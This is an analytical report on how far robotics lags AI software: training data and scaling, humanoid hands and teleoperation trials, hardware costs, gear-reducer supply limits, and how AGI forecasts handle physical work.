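Simulation costs much less per hour and can run faster than real time. The company SkildAI pretrains its models on simulated robots of many shapes. But a robot hand can't learn to grip in simulation unless the simulator models friction and contact accurately, and Rivière and Denain note that navigation skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world more reliably than object-handling skills.

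Human video is plentiful, but it doesn't record motor commands, so even V-JEPA 2 needed some robot data for training. π0.7 uses video partly through its image model, which was trained on many scenes from the web and can generate images of what success should look like, even when the VLA wasn't trained on the task. These images were critical to the robot's success on one task that reversed its usual behavior, taking food from the microwave back to the fridge.

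Robots can also record data while they work. Goldberg favours using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then having them collect data on the job. Physical Intelligence and a rival, Generalist AI, may be planning something similar. Both opened waiting lists for access to their best models on 13 October 2026, and Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* suggests that the developers could learn from the experience of the companies using them. This source of data grows slowly at first, because robots have to be fairly good before anyone wants them.

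### Do robots have scaling laws?

In language models, the error falls along a predictable curve as the amount of training data D increases:

error = c · D^(−α)

Here c and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. A law like this lets developers estimate, before paying for more data, how much it will reduce the error. The reduction may be small. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by only a fifth, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

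Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had found a scaling law for robots. It had 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled, 27 times as much data as π0, and its models predicted movements in later tasks more accurately when they had trained on more of this data. The company made the measurements itself, on its own data, and it measured how well the models predicted recorded movements, not how often robots completed tasks. A small error in a movement might not matter when a robot wipes a table, but could make it fail to insert a key.

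Even 270,000 hours are only about 31 years. If the amount doubled every year, reaching Goldberg's 100,000 years would take about 12 more years.

Ai and colleagues tested how success at real tasks scales with training data. They ranked their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. With labels for quality and speed, the robots kept improving as the team added data, even though the added data was worse. Without labels, more data could make the robots worse. So whether more data helps can depend on how developers use it. Four amounts of data on one task, spanning a factor of about three, are far too few to establish a scaling law.

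They also found that variety in the data matters. When they removed the 20% of their data with the most varied tasks, the robot did much worse at simple jobs it had never seen. It did much better when they removed a random 20% instead. This makes it less likely that millions of hours of data from the same few warehouses would produce a general robot.

Evidence about larger models is harder to interpret. Google's RT-2 had billions of weights and generalised far better than its predecessor, RT-1, which had 35 million. But RT-2 was also trained on web data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from size. Black and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their comparison of π0 with a smaller version that hadn't been trained on web data.

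The Toyota Research Institute has perhaps the most careful evidence that pretraining helps. It compared a pretrained model with specialist models in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, and the pretrained model did as well or better on nearly every task. This makes it more likely that general robot models are the right approach, but it doesn't show how much data they will need or when they will be good enough to do most manual work.

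### A better mind for the same robot

If a more capable language model could make up for a clumsy robot, progress towards the cognitive milestone would also bring the physical one closer. There is some evidence that it can, at least for planning. Black and colleagues found that π0 did better when a human expert broke a task into small commands, and that a language model given images of the scene provided some of the same benefit.

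Anthropic tested this more directly in 2026 by having language models supervise a VLA and decide whether to accept its proposed movements. With older models as supervisors, the VLA lost most of its performance. Newer models did better, but even with the best of them, the system generally did somewhat worse than the VLA alone. The strongest models did help on tasks the VLA couldn't do by itself.

A better language model can already help a robot with an unfamiliar task, but it mostly interferes when the robot has already learned the task. This may change as language models improve. They still can't supply a missing skill, such as a feel for when a screw is about to strip. The limits of today's robot hands and sensors are a separate problem.

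AI might help more by speeding up the work of teaching robots. Physical Intelligence says its partners all follow much the same routine: they record demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next. AI could take over the training and much of the analysis. But someone still has to operate the robot for the recordings, and each test lasts as long as the robot takes to do the job.

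## Humanoid robots: hands, reliability and factory output

Even if developers wrote software that could always choose a robot's next action, the robot would still need a body that could carry it out, and someone would have to build millions of those bodies. The debate over whether bodies would then be a bottleneck is mostly about humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, because in principle they could use the stairs, tools and workbenches that people already have.

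### Lighting a match with numb fingertips

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks humanoid robots' difficulties with dexterity start with touch at the fingertips. His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and the same task takes four times as long. She keeps failing to pick up the match, although she can still see it and feel forces in the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

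Video of people at work doesn't record what they feel by touch. Yet Figure and Tesla, two American makers of humanoids, had both announced that they would rely on such video to train their robots. Brooks doubts that enough video would make up for the missing touch. Huge amounts of data worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language models, he argues, but in all three cases engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech software, for instance, typically cuts a recording into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and splits each piece into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of telephone engineers' work on what a listener needs to hear. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, so developers don't yet know what to feed into the network.

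Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. They mostly learn which movement suits the present situation, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He expects that in fifteen years the robots people call humanoids will have wheels, and many will have grippers or suction cups instead of fingers. His company builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a stake in this, though he has also worked with robot hands since the 1970s.

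The match test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had learned to handle things with working fingertips and suddenly had to manage without them. A robot could learn to use other signals from the start, as a reader objected in a comment under the essay. Brooks replied that he was ruling out only ordinary cameras on their own. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity would not be enough for factory work or nursing, and gave the example of reaching into a bag and finding something by feel. This example is the most convincing part of his case, because a camera outside the bag can't see into it, however much video the robot has learned from.

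### Simple grippers and stronger arms

Robots have done more without touch than Brooks's argument would suggest. He cited the "Olympic" tasks to show how far robots had to go, but Physical Intelligence's robots soon succeeded at them about half the time using only cameras. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) also cite the company's precise work with simple grippers as a case of software making up for limited hardware. Cameras alone may work less well for tasks such as finding something in a bag, where the robot can see much less than when it puts a key in a lock.

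Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts more of the blame on software. In a January 2026 interview at Davos, he named three bottlenecks, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Two are software problems in a broad sense, because algorithms need to become more robust while learning from less data, and data about physical work is scarce. The third is that the hardware isn't good enough, especially the hands. He said that studying robotics had given him a new appreciation of how strong, reliable and dexterous the human hand is. He expected a breakthrough in 18 months to two years, between mid-2027 and early 2028.

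Arms look like less of a problem than hands. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RAIPAL*, designed a robot arm around published measurements of human arms. It can lift 20 kilograms at its peak, 2.25 times its own weight, and its end can move at 20.6 metres a second. It kept working under repeated hammer blows, and a thermal analysis indicates it can sustain nearly any load for longer than a person can. The arm is a research prototype, but it suggests engineers already know how to make arms strong and fast enough for most manual work.

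When Brooks wrote, nobody had made jointed fingers that were strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industry, which mostly uses two-jawed grippers and suction cups. In October 2026 the Chinese company AgiLink presented a hand with touch sensors over its whole surface, and by then the company had made more than 15,000 dexterous hands, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). If the sensors work as the company claims, developers could start collecting the data that Brooks thinks they need. They would still have to find out which data matters, and the fingers would have to survive years of use.

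### A person at the controls

Teleoperation can help show whether a robot is limited by its body or its software. A person who already knows how to do the job controls the robot in place of its software, so any remaining failures must come from the body or from the control link, meaning the cameras, the delay and the controls. If the person succeeds, the body is good enough for that job, but a failure is harder to interpret because the link may have caused it.

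In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026) had people operate a G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, on an active building site. The operator sat in a chair wearing a headset, moved the robot's hands by moving their own, and made it walk with foot pedals. Two people did each of two jobs ten times. They always managed to pick up a trowel, carry it about four metres and put it in a bin, but this took 18 times as long as doing it by hand. They also painted a sheet of paper with a roller, which worked 80% of the time. Most of the failures came from a poor grip on the roller. The robot's hands had touch sensors, but the operators could not feel the roller through them. The motors also overheated in long sessions.

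*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) compared the same model of robot with purpose-built machines. Surgeons and novices moved rubber rings between pegs with instruments for keyhole surgery, and people with medical training moved six pegs across a board and back. They did this holding the instruments themselves, through a G1, and through a version of da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot. The table gives average times from both studies.

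| Job | By hand | Through a G1 | Through a surgical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a trowel to a bin | 4 s | 72 s | – |
| Paint a sheet of paper | 47 s | 149 s | – |
| Move two rings between pegs | 64 s | 75 s | 43 s |
| Move six pegs across and back | 878 s | 560 s | 118 s |

The G1 humanoid did better at moving the pegs than people using hand-held keyhole instruments, probably because those instruments are so awkward. Comparing the two robots is more useful. The same people worked almost five times as fast through da Vinci as through the G1. Their intelligence was the same both times, so the difference must lie in the machines and their controls.

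Much of the shortfall may not come from the humanoid's body, although the G1's short arms were a real limit. When the researchers commanded the tip of an instrument to follow a straight line, it strayed by 1.3 millimetres, close to a surgical robot's error of about 1 millimetre. On a circle, it strayed by 10.4 millimetres. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to the computer's model of the instruments, whose dimensions they had to measure themselves because the manufacturer doesn't publish them. Better measurements could correct the model without any change to the robot. The delay between the surgeon's hand and the robot's was 156 milliseconds, just over the 150 that surgical robots should stay below.

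A senior surgeon then used the humanoid to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs, spending 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second. The team had to recalibrate or reposition the robot in both operations, and a human assistant did most of the bedside work. The second pig had a minor bile leak and some bleeding, which the team controlled. It is remarkable that a cheap general-purpose robot could do this, but the instruments were fixed to its wrists, so the operations did not test whether its fingers are good enough.

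Short tests like these probably make robot bodies look worse than they are, because the operators are still learning. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people moved an eye-surgery instrument by hand and by remote control. On their fourth attempt, they typically took 37 seconds by hand and 111 by remote control, but the gap had been shrinking by about 27 seconds with each attempt. On the building site, the operator with virtual-reality experience took a quarter less time than the novice.

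Software can also improve the link between operator and robot. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program on recordings of successful and failed attempts to predict when a movement was about to go wrong. The program then gently pushed the operator's controls in a safer direction, and people succeeded more often with the same robot.

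So with a person at the controls, a body like the G1's can already do some jobs that robots don't yet do reliably alone, though often several times more slowly than a person working directly. For at least one job, folding T-shirts with industrial arms, π0.7 has matched the person at the controls. None of these tests involved delicate finger work, where Brooks's objection is strongest.

### What an hour of robot work costs

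Slow robots can still be worth buying if they are cheap and last long enough. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, took in nearly 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 9,700 humanoids in that time, so its revenue was about $31,000 per robot. Unitree's revenue for the same six months was less than $25,000 per humanoid, based on the 7,000 or more that Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, credits it with, and some of that revenue came from robot dogs. These figures are rough, partly because AgiBot's robots can also be rented, but they are not far above the $20,000 price at which Epoch, in its earlier assessment, expected a large household market for a robot that could do the chores.

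How long a robot lasts matters at least as much as its price. The hardware cost of one hour's worth of human work is

cost = price × slowdown ÷ working life in hours

For a $25,000 robot, this gives:

| Working life | As fast as a person | 3 times slower | 18 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | $25 | $75 | $450 |
| 5,000 hours | $5 | $15 | $90 |
| 20,000 hours | $1.25 | $3.75 | $22.50 |

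The lifetimes are illustrative and, at 20 hours a day, correspond to 50 days, 250 days and just under three years. Painting at the speed of the G1 on the building site could be competitive if the robot lasted 5,000 hours, but carrying trowels could not. The table leaves out electricity, repairs and supervision, and supervision may cost the most. If a company has 100 robots that each run for 200 hours between failures, someone has to deal with a failure every two hours. Batteries affect the hardware cost less because they limit how much a robot does in a day, not over its life. A robot that works for two hours and then charges for one can still work 16 hours a day.

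Buyers will learn how well humanoid robots perform only through long use. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* lists evidence still to come, including contract renewals, the share of time robots spend working, how often people have to step in, and maintenance. Investors have not waited for this evidence, and humanoid funding roughly doubled in 2025, to $3 billion, although State of AI had predicted it would fall.

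A humanoid that works among people also has to be safe when it falls. Brooks advises staying three metres away from a full-sized one that is walking. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions increases its mass eightfold, and he concludes that its motors need at least eight times the energy to keep it balanced. Its weight also falls from twice the height, so the energy of the fall goes up 16-fold. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that factories already fence robots off from workers. Fences would not work in a nursing home, but the company called two years a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely work outside a fence.

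### Three million gears

Even if humanoid robots worked perfectly, factories would still have to build them. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that the number had been doubling every six months. Continuing that trend would give about 75 million in 2031. They doubt it will continue, because doubling is much easier from a tiny base and because most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing rather than work. Production of four-legged robots, a more established product, reached about 81,000 and was doubling every ten months. Production of robotic arms, at 570,000, was doubling about every eight years.

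If demand surged, new factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China, instead of the usual 10 to 12, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a Western car plant could take 6 to 10 months. To estimate the factory space needed, Denain and Rivière used Agility's plant, which has 70,000 square feet and aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assumed it would reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, which is similar to a car factory's output. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 of Tesla's giant factories. Building the factories would take 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

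Parts could run out sooner. The world makes billions of cameras and batteries a year, but far fewer precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Dividing the annual output of each type by the number in one robot gives the most humanoids that it could support:

| Type of reducer | Made each year | In each humanoid | Humanoids a year |
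|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (thighs and other loaded joints) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (often elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave (wrists and other tight spaces) | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

A humanoid needs all three types, so the lowest figure limits production to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times the 2025 output. The real limit is lower because other machines use the same gears, but it will rise as suppliers expand.

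Better hands would make the shortage worse. The calculation assumes a robot without very dexterous hands, but Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand. Denain and Rivière think hands like that could triple the number of reducers per robot. If the total rose from 22 to 66 and all the extra ones were strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of those gears, and the current output of 12 million would be enough for only about 214,000 humanoids. Makers might have to choose between building more robots and building more capable ones, unless simple grippers turn out to be enough.

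### A demand shock at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière also imagine that robots become good enough for most manual work at the end of 2027, close to the date Hassabis gave for his breakthrough. They assume that by then production has reached 200,000 humanoids a year and doubles every nine months, a yearly growth factor of about 2.5. In past emergencies, such as the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, sudden demand made the yearly growth factor roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times as high in the most comparable cases. A similar increase would mean that humanoid production grows by a factor of 3.5 to 5.5 each year. After three years, it would be 43 to 166 times as high, or about 9 to 33 million a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

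Limited factory capacity and gear supply lower this estimate. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years of full-speed growth. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if suppliers of gear reducers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simple hands. They assume that people manage and staff the expansion, and don't account for robots building robots.

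Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would take a long time to replace much of it. If output doubled every year after that and each robot did one person's work, the first billion would take nearly seven years. Limits on production would therefore have little effect on when the first capable robot exists, but could greatly delay when robots do most of the world's manual work. Other kinds of robot would help. After the same shock, Denain and Rivière expect 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year by the end of 2030, and production of wheeled robots can expand faster than that of humanoids because it depends less on special factories.

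### Who bought humanoids in 2026

Counts of humanoid robots vary widely, partly because the makers disagree about what to count. Unitree, for example, complains that AgiBot includes robots with wheels (El Diario Web, *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 2026). For 2025, Counterpoint counted about 16,000 humanoids, while the research firm Omdia counted 13,000 (Ngo, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, 2026). For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 and another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 from China alone in the same period (Global Times, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

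Counterpoint's series is the easiest to compare with Epoch's trend, since both start from 16,000. Doubling every six months would mean 64,000 humanoids in 2026. Counterpoint had counted just over 38,000 by the end of September, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Reaching 64,000 would take another 26,000 in three months. In August, Counterpoint forecast a little over 50,000 for the year, which corresponds to doubling about every seven months. Growth has therefore probably slowed slightly.

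Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million humanoids for 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000. Today's supply of gear reducers could support about that many if all of it went to humanoids. With modest expansion by suppliers, reducers would therefore limit production only if demand grew much faster than forecast.

Most of these robots do not yet replace workers. El Diario Web gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, from which the approximate numbers follow:

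| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Research and recording training data | 27% | 5,900 |
| Guiding visitors in public places | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, classes more than 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial". The two firms may be describing much the same market, because performing at a trade fair is a commercial use, and all the categories in Counterpoint's table except research and data add up to 70.3%.

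Some humanoid robots do real paid work, though it is undemanding. IT之家 reports that service and guide work accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, and Galbot's robots had moved from a trial to daily operation in pharmacies. AgiBot's robots also load machines and assemble parts for two manufacturers, but Counterpoint says companies are generally still testing whether the robots work in factories and warehouses.

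Non-humanoid robots can offer clearer savings. According to Global Times, magnetic robots made by the Chinese company Robot++ climb the walls of storage tanks and take four days to grind and inspect the welds. Workers need scaffolding and 15 days to a month for the same job.

Counterpoint Research predicted in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2025) that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of humanoid installations in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics together accounted for about 18%.

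## Forecasts that require a robot and forecasts that do not

Some forecasters require advanced AI to do physical work through a robot, and others do not. Their definitions tend to differ in several other ways too, so the gap between their dates is not a reliable measure of how long they expect the need for a robot body to delay AI.

### A model Ferrari

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast the answers to precisely worded questions, has two long-running questions about general AI, each with at least about 1,800 forecasters. "Weakly general AI" does not need a body, but the "first general AI system" must be able to assemble a model car. For each question, the site publishes a running median, which is the date by which forecasters collectively think there is a 50% chance that such a system will exist.

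| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 7 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The November 2025 row comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). Since then the gap has shrunk by more than two years, almost entirely because forecasters moved the later date closer. That date is not very stable. It was April 2030 in February 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), then moved three years later, and has since moved most of the way back.

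Between July and October 2026 alone, forecasters moved their predicted date for the general system almost two years earlier. Better robots probably don't explain all of that change, because Physical Intelligence released no numbered successor to π0.7 in those months, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which has no body.

The table below compares the criteria. The criteria for weakly general AI come from an early version of the question on Metaculus, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The criteria for the general system come from a copy on Manifold, another forecasting site, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

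| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for human | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on ambiguous sentences that take common sense to resolve | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam questions |
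| Technical skill | A 75th-percentile score in SAT maths, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first try |
| Video game | All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | None |
| Robot | None | Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions |

The general system therefore needs a robot, but it must also fool determined judges for two hours, which may be the harder part. Only the weakly general system has to play the video game. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, claimed that this was the only criterion left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited three different models with meeting the other three criteria, but the question requires a single system to meet all four.

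If Mollick is roughly right, the earlier date depends on when somebody gets a modern model to play a 1980s video game under the right conditions. Forecasters seem to think this may already have happened, because in late October 2026 they put a quarter of the probability before 23 September of that year. A ruling on whether a model has done this could change the gap between the two dates by a year, even if robots stayed the same.

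Adding a requirement also delays the median even if nobody expects that requirement to be met last. Suppose forecasters give the Turing test and the model car each a 50% chance by 2030, and the two are independent. The chance of both by 2030 is then only 25%. If each chance rises to 71% by 2032, the chance of both reaches 50% that year, so the robot requirement delays the median by two years.

Assembling the model car is also an easier test than the physical milestone. A single success is enough, there is no limit on time or price, and the system may use whatever arms and hands suit the job. A robot that took a week to assemble one model Ferrari would pass, even though it would be too slow to be worth employing.

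### Furniture, computers and houses

A more direct way to learn what forecasters expect of robots is to ask about robots. Metaculus has a series of ten questions written with Epoch AI, and Metaculus gave these medians in mid-October 2026:

| What the robot does on its own | Median | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Builds IKEA furniture | November 2029 | 32 |
| Builds a personal computer | February 2030 | 23 |
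| Builds a small house | August 2032 | 16 |

The first two questions require commercially available robots, which is stricter than requiring a single demonstration. Assembling a computer seems roughly as difficult as assembling a model car, yet forecasters expect robots to do it nine months before the first general AI system. If these forecasts are right, the robot would not be what delays the general system, or at least not the only thing. But a couple of dozen people made the robot forecasts and about 1,900 made the general AI forecast, so the difference could easily come from who answered.

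The forecasts are also changing. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* still had a forecast date of August 2030. Early that year, Rivière and Denain found that robots could assemble only parts of a piece of furniture, so it would be fast progress for a robot that can build a computer to be on sale by that date.

Forecasters have also become more optimistic about price. The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new* concerns a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. Forecasters put the chance at 74% in July 2026, up from 42% the previous October. Some humanoids already sell for less than $20,000, so most of the remaining doubt must be about learning from video. The reasons listed against a yes include the need for teleoperation to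 teach complex tasks.

Two other questions in the Epoch series concern mass production. Forecasters see a 60% chance that some state or organisation will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. They also expect Chinese companies to ship about two-thirds of the world's precision reducers, the gears that would run short first, by the end of 2030. Only 21 people answered the first question, and only 11 answered the second.

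### Every task and every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers contain what looks like a much larger gap. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its survey four times since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest, which it conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It includes two questions about AI that can replace people:

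- High-level machine intelligence exists when machines can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour becomes feasible when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers put a 50% chance on the first by 2042 and on the second by 2098. "Every task" already includes physical work such as laying bricks and washing patients, so the 56-year gap can't be read as the time it takes to build robots after AI has mastered thinking. An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task, people can build machines for every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first.

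The full-automation question concerns machines that people *could* build, whether or not anyone buys them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay but does not match the definition. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asked whether respondents to an earlier edition really expected AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, while the world carried on as normal for generations. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers differ so much.

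Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of surgeons and plumbers, while "task" makes them think of things computers do. If so, some of the gap reflects doubts about robots, but nobody can say how much. AI Impacts also asked only some of the participants the machine-intelligence question, so the two dates partly come from different people.

Asking for a year also gives a different answer from asking for a probability. Half of the respondents in 2023 named the year by which a milestone would have a given chance, and half gave the chance by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. The medians were:

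| What AI Impacts asked for | Machine intelligence | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within the longest period offered | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

The forecast for machine intelligence reaches a 50% chance in 20 years under one wording and in 40 years under the other. This 20-year difference comes from a change of wording that has nothing to do with AI, and it is much larger than the gap between the two Metaculus questions.

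Opinion on full automation is also polarised. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents gave chances near zero and another gave chances near 100%, so a date in the middle reflects the views of few of them. He recommends combining the two questions, which gives a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The combined forecast fairly summarises what researchers told AI Impacts, but it doesn't help us decide between two contradictory answers.

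Adamczewski found that reports of the survey mention machine intelligence far more often than full automation, so most people hear only the earlier date. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, admitted that leaving out full automation biased her headline date. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from about 105 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Both dates still call for caution, because only about one in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less than they used to.

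The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update leaves physical work out of its definition of AGI, which is AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Introducing LEAP* describes the institute's three-year survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

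The panel's AGI doesn't require a robot, yet the panel expects it almost twenty years later than Metaculus forecasters expect a system that does require one. Beating nine out of ten professionals in every desk job is much harder than passing exams and a Turing test, and the two groups also differ in how optimistic they are. With different people forecasting different milestones, the robot requirement explains very little of the gap.

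### Ten steps to 0.4%

A forecast broken into steps is easier to analyse because the robot step has a separate probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) submitted such a forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, to a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, were not hostile to AI.

The contest was about AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpreted this as including physical tasks and requiring AI to be in use at scale by 2043, at less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour's human work. They listed ten steps that would all have to happen and multiplied the probabilities. The last column shows what the product would be if that one step were certain.

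| Step | Probability | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.7% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 0.7% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | 0.9% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.6% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.6% |
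| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.4% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

Perfect robots would therefore raise the estimate only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Treating the running-cost step, which is most closely related to better chips, as certain would raise it to 2.5%, and treating both steps as certain would raise it to about 4%. Even if all five technical steps were certain, the other five would keep the estimate at 38%, which is within the contest judges' range of about 10% to 45%.

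Some of these probabilities are calculated. The 95%, for example, comes from assuming one severe depression every 200 years, or about a 10% chance in twenty years, and an even chance that it delays AI past 2043. Others are closer to guesses, and the reasons given for both software steps begin with "Hard to say".

### Conditional on what?

The usual complaint about a calculation like this is that the steps aren't independent. They don't have to be. The chance that A and B both happen is always

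P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

so multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose AI progress turns out either fast or slow, with equal chances, and that good algorithms and good robots each have a 90% chance if it is fast and 10% if it is slow. Each has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those gives 25%. But if the algorithms arrive, progress was probably fast, and the chance of the robots rises to 82%. The right answer is 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%.

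Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they used the second approach, and several of their estimates support this. They assume that chip factories and power plants would be built much faster in a world close to transformative AI, and that war and regulation would be more likely. They also account for AI speeding up robotics in their 60% estimate for robots.

The chance that all ten steps succeed is still low. If the estimate for every step except the depression were a tenth higher (66% instead of 60%, for instance), the product would be 2.4 times as high, but still only 0.9%.

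One critic objected that excellent results in one area can make up for poor results in another. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above its own average. The chance for the sum is 50%, but the method gives 3%. The authors replied that conditional probabilities account for this. That works if every step is necessary, but if advanced AI can be developed without one of them, conditioning doesn't help, because that step shouldn't be on the list.

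The 40% estimate for fast learning seems most vulnerable to this objection. The critic said that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, that developers can train thousands of copies of an AI in parallel, and that AI could learn to do research long before it learned every trade. The authors answered that time would be short if AGI arrived in, say, 2038, and that feedback from the real world is slow. They said self-driving cars had learned more slowly than teenagers despite enormous investment, because simulators are imperfect and learning from crashes is expensive. One of them also found it hard to imagine an AI becoming a great swimming teacher through trial and error with children.

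The argument is good for swimming teachers, but it doesn't justify the same factor for work at a computer, where feedback is often fast and easy to get. The author who gave the example also conceded that AI might first become excellent at AI research and use that to learn everything else quickly. The step may not be needed at all for the cognitive milestone.

The critics also questioned the robot step. One argued that how good a robot must be depends on the AI controlling it, and that an AI far more capable than people might manage with existing robot bodies. The authors replied that these bodies would be inadequate for most jobs even with human-level AI, whereas human bodies repair themselves, last for decades and have excellent sensors. They also noted that plenty of people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly any company hired them to do it.

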